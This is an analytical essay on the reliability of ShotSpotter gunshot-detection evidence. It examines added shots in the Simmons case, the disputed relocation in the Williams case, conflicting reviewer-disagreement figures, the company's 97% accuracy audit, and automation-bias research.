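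### How easily a search finds another bang

Even an unbiased analyst may find an extra "shot" by chance, if the search covers enough audio. Max notes that traffic, building work and many other sources routinely produce impulsive noises in cities. Suppose that sounds an analyst would accept as a gunshot occur at random at an average rate λ. The probability that a stretch of audio of length *T* contains none of them is exp(−λ*T*), so the probability that it contains at least one is

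1 − exp(−λ*T*).

The true rate on Immel Street that night is unknown. If, for example, such sounds occurred twice a minute on average, a three-second stretch would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a 30-second stretch about 63% of the time.

These figures determine how strongly a newly found sound supports the claim that there was another shot. Suppose a search would pick up a real extra shot 90% of the time, and let *p* be the probability from the formula above. Finding at least one shot-like sound then has a likelihood ratio of (0.9 + 0.1*p*) / *p*.

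| Audio searched | Shot-like sounds per minute | Chance of finding one with no extra shot | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2 | 10% | about 10 |
| 8 seconds | 2 | 23% | about 4 |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 63% | about 1.5 |
| 3 seconds | 0.1 | 0.5% | about 180 |

The formula treats the sounds as independent, which is only roughly true. Fireworks and hammering come in runs, so the risk is higher in a noisy minute and lower in a quiet one.

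The short window seems fairer to the police in the Simmons case. Ferrigno described a shot followed by his own return fire, and the extra sound came about two seconds before the other four. A bang 20 seconds earlier would not have fitted his account. But the short window is appropriate only if police and prosecutors would have ignored such a bang. If they would have taken any extra sound as confirmation that Simmons had a gun, the relevant window is all the audio Bresler searched.

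The rate matters as much as the window. An analyst who accepts only sounds that reached several sensors at times consistent with an origin in that backyard will reject most sounds from doors and exhausts elsewhere in the neighbourhood. That could lower the rate to roughly that in the last row, where a find would be strong evidence. It is unclear whether the first sound passed such a check. Greene used software that displayed the location of the sounds, but the Democrat and Chronicle had reported that the automatic system could not fix a specific location. Neither the 2023 ruling nor the 2025 order gives the number of sensors that picked up the first sound.

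Contextual bias would raise λ, the rate at which an analyst mistakes other sounds for shots. If hoping to find a shot led an analyst to accept twice as many of these sounds, the chance of a false find in three seconds would rise from 10% to 18%. The likelihood ratio would fall from about 10 to about 5, even though the recording and the report would be the same.

The defence could have estimated the rate by counting similar bangs in a longer stretch of the same night's audio, but the company supplied only eight seconds. Half an hour would contain about 60 bangs at a rate of two a minute, and only three at 0.1 a minute. Elizabeth Riley, one of Simmons's lawyers, argued that the sensors might have picked up other bursts before or after the clip. The prosecutor Julie Hahn answered that the company had reviewed the audio thoroughly and would have handed over any other sounds. But someone looking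 for gunshots has no obvious reason to list the bangs he decided were something else, and company policy was to keep incidental sounds out of the clips it released.

Simmons was on a ventilator until 4 April. If the sensors overwrote their audio within about 30 hours, as SoundThinking's current documents describe, the recording was gone by the morning of the 3rd, before he could have asked for a search of his own. Police could ask on the first night, but had a reason to do so only if the existing count was lower than their account required. Over many cases, searches requested for this reason will add some real shots and some false ones, while false shots already in the count will tend to stay there unless somebody has a reason to question them.

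### Shots that the automatic system misses

A count that rises after a police request can have an innocent explanation. The automatic record is often incomplete, and nobody searches for missing shots until someone reports them. The NYPD policy describes a one-second lead-in, so a single shot two seconds before a burst would fall outside the clip unless it triggered the system by itself. The policy covers a different city ten years later, but ShotSpotter describes the same basic design in its complaint, with short automatic clips to protect privacy and a wider search later.

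Sensors can also miss individual shots within an incident they otherwise detect. SoundThinking (2023) lists an obstructed muzzle, a weapon fired in an enclosed space and a calibre of .25 or smaller among the possible reasons. If the nine-millimetre casing came from the Ruger, its calibre was too large to be the reason, but a building or a body could have muffled a shot in a backyard, and the system had already missed one of Ferrigno's shots.

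A real missed shot would therefore look the same in the records as a false one, because in both cases the count rises after a request and matches what police expected. Telling them apart requires evidence that does not depend on what the analyst hears.

In the Chicago case of *United States v. Godinez*, prosecutors charged Ernesto Godinez with shooting a federal agent in 2018. According to *Shots in the Dark*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the gunshot detection system at first recorded only two shots, both fired by law enforcement. Police asked the company behind the system to re-examine the data by hand, and an analyst found five more. The agent's wound is good reason to think the automatic count was too low, because the shot that caused it was probably not one of the first two. But the wound accounts for only one of the five added shots, and an analyst who knew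 of it would have expected to find another shot.

The courts did not resolve that question either. In its suit against VICE, ShotSpotter said that the defence failed to persuade the trial judge that the technology was unsound, and that the appeal court found the judge had made an error but noted that it was unrelated to the system's reliability. One of the tweets the company sued over quotes an employee's testimony that police make requests "on a semi-regular basis". The tweet called them requests to invent gunshots, which ShotSpotter denies, but the testimony suggests that police made requests of some kind in more than a few famous cases.

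A lower count can also help the prosecution. The Innocence Project's brief in the Simmons case, as summarised by the Democrat and Chronicle, described the prosecution of a man in Rensselaer County, New York, who was accused of firing at a police officer. Two ShotSpotter analysts disagreed about the recording. One heard four gunshots, while the other heard three and thought the fourth sound was probably a car backfiring. The second analyst may well have been right about the car, but he overrode the first and told the jury there had been three shots, which matched the prosecution's theory.

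## When the reported place of a sound changes

The location in a gunshot report depends less on human hearing than the label or the shot count does, because it is calculated with a formula. An analyst's judgement can still affect which sensors are used, which pulse on each recording counts as the direct sound, and which street address the report attaches to the coordinates. The best-known accusation of bias over a location, from the Chicago prosecution of Michael Williams, concerned a street address.

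### Choosing sensors and pulses

Suppose two sensors, A and B, stand 600 metres apart, and someone fires a gun on the line between them, 250 metres from A and 350 from B. The sound travels 100 metres further to B than to A. An echo reaches B 0.2 seconds after the direct sound, and the analyst mistakes it for the direct sound. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so the delay adds 68 metres to the apparent difference, making it 168. The two distances must still add up to 600, so the estimate puts the gun 216 metres from A and 384 from B. The estimated position moves 34 metres towards A, half of the added 68, because every metre closer to A is also a metre further from B.

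It is easy to mistake an echo for the direct sound. According to Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*, the direct sound may carry only a small fraction of the energy that reaches a sensor, so the tallest peak on the waveform can be an echo. ShotSpotter's software therefore looks for a sharp rise after relative quiet, then searches for the largest set of pulses whose timings fit a single origin. Echoes tend not to fit because their delays differ from sensor to sensor. In one of the paper's examples, three of five sensors picked up strong echoes of a pistol, but only the first pulse from each shot had timings at all five that fit a single position.

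This check is stronger with more sensors. Three sensors give one position, or sometimes two possible positions, but no extra data to test the result. With four, each group of three gives its own position, so a disagreement shows that a pulse is wrong but not which one. With five or more, the software can identify the bad pulse and drop it.

A police account could bias the reported location most when there are only three or four sensors. An analyst who has four conflicting positions and has heard where officers found the casings might choose the position nearest the casings. That choice would often be correct, but the location would no longer be independent of the casings.

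Extra sensors also reduce the effect of an error in one pulse. If *N* sensors surround the source evenly and one pulse has a path error of *e* metres, a least-squares fit moves by about 2*e*/*N* metres. The 68-metre error would shift the estimate by 34 metres with four sensors and 7 metres with 19. In practice the software would probably reject that echo because it would arrive 200 milliseconds late, while every pulse in the sets that Calhoun and colleagues published arrived within 40 milliseconds of its predicted time.

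The formula used to calculate the location also affects the result. At one test site, a method that uses the first sensor as its reference located only 26 of 36 shots, with a typical error of about 18 metres. The method that Calhoun and colleagues preferred located all 36, with a typical error of about 8 metres.

Critics doubt that these checks work well enough in a city. The Innocence Project (2025), in a brief supporting a defendant before the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, cites a study in which sensors without a clear line to the source misjudged the direction of a sound up to 60% of the time. ShotSpotter locates sounds mainly by timing across several sensors, so this figure cannot be converted into a rate of wrong locations. The brief also cites more directly relevant research in which strong wind could double the location error. A wind of 10 metres a second shifts a sound about 15 metres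 in the time the sound takes to travel 500 metres. Software can correct for a steady wind, but the nearest reliable wind measurement may come from an airport miles away.

### The company's tests in Pittsburgh

Calhoun and colleagues' paper appears to be the most detailed published test of how accurately ShotSpotter locates gunfire. In December 2018, Pittsburgh police fired three kinds of handgun into a bullet trap at nine sites. They fired 324 shots in 162 tests, each a single shot or a burst of three. The live system detected every test and placed 96.9% of them within 25 metres of the gun. When the researchers reanalysed the data with their preferred method, the typical error ranged from 0.36 metres at the best site to 6.44 metres at the worst.

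They also simulated sparser networks by drawing sensors at random from those that had picked up the shots. With six sensors, the method placed 96.3% of incidents within 15 metres. More than six brought little further improvement.

The conditions were favourable. Police fired on a still night after the leaves had fallen, and the network was unusually dense, with a median of 10 sensors contributing to each location. Most nearby buildings were detached and one to three storeys, but larger buildings beside some sites produced loud echoes. The simulation used sensors on all sides of the gun, while the sound of real gunfire at the edge of a network or in a strong wind may reach sensors on only one side. All eight researchers worked for ShotSpotter and owned part of it. They published audio and the selected pulses, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they did not disclose how the software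 selects pulses.

The tests are good evidence that the system can locate outdoor gunfire to within a few metres when many sensors detect it, but they did not test for contextual bias. Company staff recorded the firing positions themselves, and the paper describes no attempt to hide those positions from the people who reanalysed the data. The researchers also did not give analysts a false location to see whether their estimates moved towards it. Such an experiment would be relevant to casework because police do sometimes ask the company to check a location. Sam Klepper, then a senior executive at ShotSpotter, told VICE that this happened in "a tiny number of cases".

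### What changed in the Williams case

On 31 May 2020, during the unrest that followed the police murder of George Floyd, a bullet hit 25-year-old Safarian Herring in the head while Michael Williams was giving him a lift. Williams took him to hospital, where Herring died two days later. Williams said someone had fired into the car from outside. Police came to believe that Williams had shot Herring inside the car, and they arrested Williams on 28 August.

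According to a defence motion described in VICE's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (2021), nineteen sensors picked up a bang at 11:46 p.m. and the software classed it as a firework. The table compares the record from that night with the forensic report that ShotSpotter produced the following February, after the arrest.

| Detail | Real-time record, 31 May 2020 | Forensic report, 8 February 2021 | Could a police theory have influenced the change? |
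|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Firework, then gunshot after review | Gunshot | No, the change came before the alert |
| Coordinates | Near South Stony Island Avenue and East 63rd Street | About 23 metres away, at the same intersection | In principle |
| Street address | 5700 South Lake Shore Drive, about a mile away | An address close to the coordinates | In principle |

A real-time reviewer changed the label within about a minute. As IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations* points out, police had not yet received the alert, so no detective could have had a theory about Williams, and it makes little sense to suppose that the company changed the label for the police.

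The relabelling was still an untested human judgement. The reviewer overruled the software on a weekend when protesters were setting off fireworks. Later evidence gives the decision some support, since somebody did shoot Herring, and ShotSpotter (2022) says that Williams himself placed the gunfire at that intersection. But this does not prove that the recorded bang was the shot that killed Herring, and the reviewer knew none of it when choosing the label.

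The address changed months later, when an analyst could have known about the suspect and his car. ShotSpotter says the original coordinates fell inside Jackson Park, a large park whose official address is about a mile from the intersection. The software correctly returned the park's only address, but that address was useless for finding the source of the sound. The forensic report replaced it with an address near the coordinates.

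### How an address became a mile-long move

Williams's public defender argued that human involvement had "dramatically transformed" the ShotSpotter data into the centrepiece of a murder case. VICE took up the argument in July 2021, and its original article said that an analyst had changed the alert's coordinates to a place near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. If that had been true, it would have been strong evidence of bias or something worse, because the analyst would have moved the reported location a mile to a place that supported the prosecution's case.

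The Associated Press (2022) issued a clarification the following March, after the company gave it the full real-time alert. Its original story had correctly described a change of address and included the company's explanation. The clarification added that the maps and coordinates in both reports "remained around the same intersection".

ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply in Further Opposition* (2022), filed in its defamation suit against VICE, puts the two maps side by side. It also lists corrections by five other publications, including the Daily Mail and a law review. VICE's lawyer replied that the address had changed, and that the difference between "address" and "coordinates" did not alter the gist of the story. But a claim about bias depends on that difference, because moving the coordinates would change the acoustic finding and correcting an address does not.

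VICE later corrected the article, acknowledging in an editor's note that both reports identified the same intersection. Some of the other corrections went slightly too far in the company's favour. For example, the law review wrote that the two reports had "the same GPS coordinates", but the company told IPVM the coordinates were about 23 metres apart.

Those 23 metres are the only part of the relocation that involved sound. With 19 sensors, one misread echo should have had little effect, though fewer sensors on the park side of the intersection could have made the position less certain. The forensic analysis may also have used different pulses or a different formula from the real-time system. The shift is within the company's 25-metre benchmark, so it is unremarkable for a recalculation.

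An analyst who knew where the car had been could still have moved the sound a few metres towards it. The company's figure doesn't rule this out, because it gives the distance but not the direction. But the prosecution had little need for such a shift, since both sets of coordinates were at the intersection where the camera had recorded the car. An unbiased analyst would also have replaced the park's address, which was wrong regardless of who fired. The case is therefore weak evidence that a police theory swayed an analyst.

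In June 2022 Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court dismissed ShotSpotter's defamation suit against VICE. He wrote that the location "was in fact changed", and gave the park address as the reason. The case was about whether VICE's statements were defamatory, so he did not decide whether bias had affected an analyst. ShotSpotter drew attention to his remark that "sloppy reporting" does not establish recklessness.

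Rennie also found "a pattern of alterations", some of them at the request of police. He based this finding on testimony by Paul Greene, the company's forensic engineer, in two other cases, including the Rochester prosecution in which analysts added a fourth and fifth shot. A lawyer there asked Greene whether the company regularly changed a label on a customer's instruction. "It happens all the time," he replied, adding that the company had refused some requests. There were good reasons to look for police influence on ShotSpotter's records, but the Williams relocation turned out to be a poor example of it.

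### An accurate location and a theory it could not support

Police expectations can affect how investigators use a location even if no analyst changes it. According to Burke, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), the key evidence against Williams in Chicago was a bang at a known time and place, and video of his car there at that time. This evidence fitted the theory that Williams had shot Herring in the car, and police also thought his account was inconsistent, as CBS News' *Murder Of Safarian Herring Remains Unsolved After Charges Were Dropped* reports. But Williams agreed that he had been at the intersection when somebody fired, so the location could not help to decide between his account and the police theory.

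More precise coordinates would not have solved the problem. A car is about two metres wide, and the typical error at several of the Pittsburgh sites was larger than that, so even under good conditions the system may be unable to tell a gun inside a car from one beside it. Its height estimates are less accurate, with typical errors of about 18 metres, so they can't show which floor of a building a shot came from. Greene told a San Francisco court in 2017 that "the dot on the map is simply a starting point."

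The fact that the sensors picked up a bang at all may have helped Williams more than the prosecution. The bodywork of a closed car muffles a shot, and ShotSpotter's contract with Chicago police warned them not to rely on the system to detect most gunfire inside vehicles or buildings. Suppose the sensors pick up 90% of shots outside a car and 10% of those inside, and that some unrelated sound would have caused a gunshot alert at that intersection at that time with a probability of 5%. The probability of an alert is then

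0.9 + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.905 if someone fired outside the car, and

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.145 if someone fired inside it.

An alert would be about six times as probable on Williams's account as on the prosecution's. Nobody knows the true figures, and the ratio could be lower because Williams said the bullet came through an open window, which would also have let out some of the noise of a shot fired inside. If the sensors picked up 60% of shots from a car with its window down, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The ratio would favour the prosecution only if the system detected shots inside the car more often than those outside, which is hard to believe.

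Investigators who already suspected Williams could easily miss this. Someone who thinks the shot came from inside the car will see an alert at the right place and time as confirmation, without asking how likely the alert would be if the shot had come from outside. Max quotes an Associated Press report that the ShotSpotter evidence "anchored" the in-car theory, although the police report gave no motive. In a later lawsuit, Williams alleged that officers had "put blind faith in ShotSpotter evidence" (The Washington Times, 2022). The allegation describes a plausible combination of automation bias and confirmation bias.

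In a statement on the case, the company says that after learning of the prosecution's theory, it warned prosecutors that the system was not designed to pick up shots inside a closed car and that the acoustic evidence did not support their theory (SoundThinking, 2026). It calls this step unprecedented and believes it led to Williams's release. The company does not say there when it learned of the theory. If that was after 8 February 2021, the theory could not have influenced the forensic report.

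The company has not been fully consistent about the limits of its system. It told IPVM that the system "cannot" detect shots in a car, which is stronger than saying that it is not designed to. In a 2021 post quoted by CBS News, chief executive Ralph Clark wrote that the company's forensic reports are for shots fired outdoors, and he counted "the ones in this case" among the indoor or in-car shots that they exclude. Without ground truth, the alert cannot show where the fatal shot was fired. If the shot was fired inside the car and the system could not detect it, the bang must have been something else, and the reviewer may have been wrong to call it a gunshot. If the shot came from outside, the label was probably right and the murder charge was wrong.

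### Dismissal and judgment

Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence after the defence asked for a hearing on whether the method was scientifically valid. Jonathan Manes, a lawyer at the MacArthur Justice Center who later represented Williams in his lawsuit, said that prosecutors "just ran away from it". The company denied this and said that the evidence did not fit the prosecutors' case. Both explanations could be true, since prosecutors would have struggled to defend evidence that its own supplier said did not support their theory. The Cook County State's Attorney's office said only that the evidence as a whole was insufficient. In July 2021 a judge dismissed the charges at the prosecutors' request, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

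Williams sued Chicago a year later but did not name the company as a defendant. In March 2026, WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reported that the city would pay him $500,000. He had accepted an offer of judgment, which lets a defendant end a federal lawsuit by agreeing to pay a stated sum. The city said the judgment includes no finding that his claims were valid or that the city was responsible. The lawsuit ended without a trial on how much weight detectives had given the alert, or whether they would have suspected Williams without it.

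## Whether human review corrects the software's errors

The software classified the sound in the Williams case as a firecracker with 98% confidence, according to the Associated Press, but a reviewer overruled it. ShotSpotter regards such decisions as a strength of its system. In a reply to critics, the company stressed that only trained reviewers, not its two algorithms, send alerts to police.

### What a listener can add

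Software that reacts to sudden loud noises will pick up more than gunfire. Max lists jackhammers, nail guns, loud trucks and helicopters among the sounds that people have blamed for false alerts. In 2011 the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, dropped ShotSpotter because firecrackers and backfiring cars kept sending deputies to false alarms. The company hired its first reviewers that year. A trained listener might recognise the steady beat of a jackhammer, or the whistle of a rocket before it bursts. According to SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a police-reform group, reviewers can see the direction of the sensors that picked up the sound, as well as the clip and its waveform.

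Human review helps most when reviewers and the software make different mistakes. Suppose the software mistakes 10% of fireworks for gunshots, and reviewers would also mistake 10% if they heard them all. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, 1% of fireworks lead to a false alert, but this rises to 10% if both misclassify the same fireworks. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, because distance and echoes make a sound harder for anyone to classify, and because the software learns from reviewers' past decisions.

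Reviewers are also better able to remove false alarms, such as fireworks, than to recover missed gunshots, because they never hear the sounds the software discards.

Complaints about false alarms continued after 2011. In 2018 the police chief of Fall River, Massachusetts, ended the city's contract, saying the system had reported too many false alarms and missed real shootings. Max gives several similar examples. These cases suggest that review did not eliminate the errors, but they don't show how many there would have been without it.

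### Two figures for disagreement

ShotSpotter said in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the machine's classification more than 90% of the time, and that it had invested in them for the other 10%. But according to Max, a company letter to Chicago council members in February 2022 shows that over eleven months of 2021 reviewers rejected 648,332 of the software's gunfire classifications in Chicago and affirmed 43,060, a rejection rate of 94%.

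These figures cannot both describe how often reviewers reject the software's gunfire labels. ShotSpotter published 291,726 alerts across all its clients in 2021. If those were the 90% of gunfire labels that reviewers accepted, they rejected about 32,000 nationwide. The letter's figure for Chicago alone is 20 times as high.

The most likely explanation is that the Chicago total includes every sound the software passed to a reviewer, however the software had labeled it. The Williams recording shows that reviewers receive sounds the software has labeled as fireworks. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* explains that the software gives each incident a percentage probability of being gunfire before a reviewer listens. In *Of Kitchen Strainer Algorithms, Cherrypicked Data, and Ignoring Positive News*, an article on the police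 website Officer.com, the company describes the software as only "weeding out" non-gunshots so that reviewers receive a manageable number of sounds.

On this reading, a reviewer who dismisses a sound that the software rated 2% likely to be gunfire has agreed with the software, but the dismissal would still count as a rejection in the Chicago figures. Both published figures could then be correct. However, Max calls the 691,392 sounds gunfire classifications. If he is right, the 10% figure was wrong or measured something else. The company did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether the ratio still held.

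Even on the more favourable reading, reviewers often reject the software's gunfire labels. If they disagreed with exactly 10% of the labels on the Chicago sounds, they overruled about 69,000. The rejection rate for gunfire labels is lowest if all of the overruled labels were for gunfire. Reviewers would then have rejected about 69,000 gunfire labels and accepted 43,060, a rejection rate of 62%.

Max sees only two explanations for the 94% figure, that the software is highly inaccurate or that it is accurate and reviewers spoil its results. A third possibility is that the company deliberately set the software to let doubtful sounds through. That design is reasonable if reviewers are good at rejecting those sounds, but it gives them a lot of work. If they heard all 691,392 sounds, they received a new one from Chicago alone about every 42 seconds, day and night.

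### Why disagreement does not measure accuracy

A reviewer who overrules the software may be correcting an error or creating one. The table shows two imaginary teams that each review 1,000 sounds, 900 of which the software labeled correctly. Each team overrules the software 100 times.

| | Reviewer agrees | Reviewer overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | Correct label stays: Team A 890, Team B 820 | Reviewer creates an error: Team A 10, Team B 80 |
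| Software wrong | Error stays: Team A 10, Team B 80 | Reviewer corrects an error: Team A 90, Team B 20 |

Both teams overrule the software 10% of the time. Team A ends with 980 correct labels, 80 more than the software alone, while Team B ends with 840, 60 fewer. When the only choice is between gunfire and something else, review improves accuracy if more than half of the overrulings are right. Neither the 10% nor the 94% figure shows whether most overrulings were right, because nobody has published what made the sounds.

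The Chicago figures also show how a small error rate can produce many false alerts when most sounds are not gunfire. If reviewers heard all 691,392 sounds and matched the 99% accuracy required of trainees, both on gunshots and on other sounds, they would have missed about 370 real gunshots, and about 6,500 of the 43,060 alerts sent to police (15%) would have been false.

Reviewers could do much better than that if most of the sounds were obviously helicopters or trucks. But the company claims that well under 1% of its alerts are false. To achieve the 0.36% rate its auditors reported, Chicago's reviewers would have had to accept only about one in 4,200 of the non-gun sounds they heard.

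### The 97% claim

SoundThinking's main evidence that its final labels are right is an accuracy rate of 97%. Its contracts guarantee at least 90%, using a formula that amounts to

accuracy = 1 − (false positives + false negatives) / (alerts + false negatives).

A false positive is an alert for something other than gunfire, and a false negative is gunfire that produced no alert. The formula is reasonable if both counts are known.

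The company commissioned a consultancy, Edgeworth Analytics, to check the figure. Its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) confirmed an accuracy of 97.69% for 2019 to 2021, with false positives at 0.36%. The auditors counted only errors that clients had reported and that ShotSpotter had then investigated and accepted, so a false alert that police did not report counted as correct. They did not listen to recordings or test the system.

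This method could greatly understate the rate of false alerts. If 1,000 of a city's 10,000 alerts were false and police reported 36 of them, the recorded rate would be 0.36% instead of 10%. When Max's office subpoenaed every reclassification notice that Chicago had sent the company in 2020, it received a list of 27. The city's inspector general reported that officers found no evidence of a gun crime after 37,274 of 41,830 alerts (89%) in 2020 and part of 2021.

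The 89% is not an error rate either, because people who fire a gun can leave before police arrive, and revolvers do not eject their casings. Chicago's true share of false alerts could therefore lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

Police have more reason to report missed gunshots than false alerts, because a wounded person proves that somebody fired, but officers who find an empty street have little proof that the alert was false. Consistent with this, false positives made up only about a sixth of the errors in the 2019 to 2021 audit. In 2023 Chicago police reported hundreds of missed shootings to the company, according to South Side Weekly's *Missed Shots*.

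Because some clients might report too few errors, the auditors recalculated accuracy without the tenth of clients that reported the fewest potential errors, and again after raising those clients' reporting to the level of the client at the 10th percentile. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. But the client at the 10th percentile still reports fewer potential errors than about nine-tenths of clients, so the test would not reveal a problem that nearly all clients shared. A comparison with a few cities where officers had investigated every alert thoroughly would have been more informative.

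SoundThinking replies that clients have a financial reason to report errors, since their fees fall if accuracy drops below 90%. It also says that agencies normally report mistakes but do not confirm correct alerts, and that 99% of customers stay. The financial incentive is real but weak. A city with 43,060 alerts and no missed gunshots would have to show that about 4,300 alerts were false before it saved any money, and an officer who finds nothing usually cannot tell whether an alert was false. Customer retention shows that police value the service, but they might value it even if it produced many false alarms.

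Some criticism of the figure also goes too far. *Research Findings*, from the campaign website End Police Surveillance, calls it "just a tally of customer complaints" and claims that Chicago police never complain about alerts that lead to nothing. The description is close to the truth, although the company also investigates each complaint. The claim about Chicago police is hard to reconcile with the 27 notices unless all of them concerned missed gunshots. Three computer scientists, Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), more carefully concluded that the company's methods of reporting accuracy lack a reasonable level of scientific rigour.

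### Newer evaluations and Chicago's 95%

Later audits used the same method, calculating accuracy from client reports. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) added a year of data and found 97.63% accuracy for 2022. SoundThinking was still citing 97% in 2024, when New York City's comptroller published a critical audit. In the eight months the comptroller's staff examined, police could not confirm a shooting after 80% to 92% of alerts, according to ASIS's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*.

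The NYC Comptroller's audit, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*, made five recommendations, including that police adopt accuracy standards that take better account of unconfirmed alerts. Police rejected three of the five. SoundThinking replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing" because it ignored whether alerts help police respond quickly and save lives. That is a fair point about sending patrols, where a false alarm may be worth the trouble, but it is less relevant in a criminal trial, where the question is whether a particular sound was a gunshot.

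In 2025 the Wilson Center at Duke University's law school evaluated ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, North Carolina. Alerts without a matching 911 call led to evidence or victims less often than alerts with one. Many of them involved only a few rounds or were labelled "probable gunfire". The lower rate could mean that reviewers' doubts were justified, but a single shot also leaves less evidence than a long burst. The researchers had no data on whether officers had verified reported gunshots at the scene, so they could not compare the accuracy of alerts and 911 calls.

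Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 and has been looking for a replacement. The city issued its *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Gun Violence Detection Technology* in February 2025, and nine companies bid, including SoundThinking. According to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*, the city wants a system that reports incidents and their positions within 60 seconds "with 95% accuracy", but it is unclear whether any system can meet the city's specifications.

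Whether ShotSpotter meets a 95% accuracy standard depends on the definition of accuracy. It already exceeds 95% by SoundThinking's formula, but it would fall far short if 95% of alerts had to lead to physical evidence or a witness. If accuracy means the share of all sounds labelled correctly, a program that never reported a gunshot would nearly pass, since it would have agreed with reviewers on 94% of the Chicago sounds from 2021. A useful standard would set separate limits for missed gunshots and false alerts, and define how the city will determine what made each sound.

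In October 2026 the city announced a trial in six police districts, partly to "independently evaluate vendors' claims", WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports. Officials are now revising the plan, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026) reports that on 18 November the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. Testing a system on ordinary street noise would reveal a good deal about its speed and reliability, but little about false alerts unless the city also set off sounds of its own.

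### How a machine's answer affects the person checking it

Reviewers may be less useful as a check if the software's answer influences their own. The best evidence of this influence in forensic work comes from an experiment with fingerprint examiners. A computer ranks candidates from a database by their similarity to the crime-scene print, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. The examiners made more false matches near the top of the list.

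In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2011), Dror and colleagues tested the effect of the ranking. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each (55,200 comparisons) as part of the examiners' normal casework. The researchers knew which candidate was the true match and moved it to different positions to see whether examiners judged the same print differently when the computer appeared to rate it higher or lower.

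The true match's position in the ranked list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners sometimes made false matches even when the true match was further down the list. As Max notes, the ranking also led examiners to study some candidates less thoroughly.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than the study of five examiners or the Madrid case, because it included thousands of decisions and the researchers knew the right answers. It also shows that automation bias can lead to both false alarms and missed gunshots. Until 2022, reviewers could see the software's gunfire rating, and a high rating might have led them to accept a firework too readily. A reviewer who sees the label "helicopter" might dismiss a gunshot after a brief listen.

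The Chicago figures could be evidence against automation bias, depending on how the software labelled the 691,392 sounds. If it labelled them all as gunfire, reviewers overruled it 94% of the time. But if it labelled most of them as something else, reviewers usually agreed with it, and the figures don't show whether they based their decisions on what they heard or on what they saw on the screen.

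*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, such as the reviewer's task.

The result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the machine. The voice-comparison study resembles the hotel-review experiment, since listeners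 who saw the system's answers did not outperform the system.

Whether gunshot review resembles the bird or the hotel-review example depends on whether reviewers recognise gunfire better than the software does. They may well do so, because the software can make crude errors, such as the helicopter label in Rochester. But the disagreement figures cannot establish this, because they rest on the assumption that the reviewer is right. Tom Chittum, then a ShotSpotter vice president, told the Associated Press that data from "millions of incidents" proved that human review adds accuracy. Unless the sources of those sounds were known, the data would show only how often reviewers and software agree.

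### A test on sounds of known origin

To find out whether human review corrects the software's errors, researchers would need to test the software, the reviewers and the two together on sounds whose source is known. ShotSpotter's published field tests do not do this. In the Pittsburgh test, police fired only guns, so the researchers could not measure how often the system mistakes fireworks for gunfire. Max notes that two older tests, from 1997 and 2006, did not measure false positives either, and both took place before the company had reviewers. At a council hearing in 2021, chief executive Ralph Clark acknowledged that the company does not run validation tests on its installed systems, and cited its long experience instead.

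Such a test is feasible. Max describes a trial of a rival system, SECURES, in two Virginia cities. Agencies independent of the developer planned and ran the trial. They fired guns to measure missed gunshots, and set off firecrackers and other fireworks to measure false alerts. The people who ran the trial wrote that they could not use dispatch records or officers' reports to assess accuracy, and that their results applied only to those two cities.

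For ShotSpotter, an independent team could fire several kinds of gun within an existing sensor network, and set off fireworks, run nail guns and make cars backfire at the same places. It would vary the distance, direction, weather and background noise, and withhold the log of what made each sound from the company until the end. The same recordings would then go through three tests.

| Test | What happens | What it measures |
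|---|---|---|
| Software alone | The software labels every recording, with its settings fixed in advance | How good the labels would be without review |
| Reviewer alone | Reviewers hear a random selection, including sounds the software would discard, and see no machine label | How well people recognise gunfire by themselves |
| Both together | Other reviewers hear what the software passes on, with their usual screen and time limit | How good the service's final labels are |

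Reviewers should receive the test sounds among their ordinary work, since people who know they are taking a test may listen more carefully. Some should hear the same clip twice, weeks apart, to see whether they are consistent. To measure automation bias directly, the team could show half the reviewers a clip labelled "firework" and the other half the same clip labelled "gunfire". (An experiment that varies what police have told the listener would answer a separate question.)

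The scoring has to account for the software's threshold. Suppose the software alone detects 84% of gunshots and wrongly accepts 16% of other sounds, while the software and reviewers together detect 69% and wrongly accept 7%. Under the signal detection model, software with a *d*′ of 2 would produce the same change on its own if the company raised its threshold from 1.0 to 1.5. The reviewers would only have made the system more cautious, which a change of setting could also have done. If the software and reviewers together detected 80% of gunshots and still wrongly accepted 7% of other sounds, the reviewers would have improved on what the software could do alone at any threshold.

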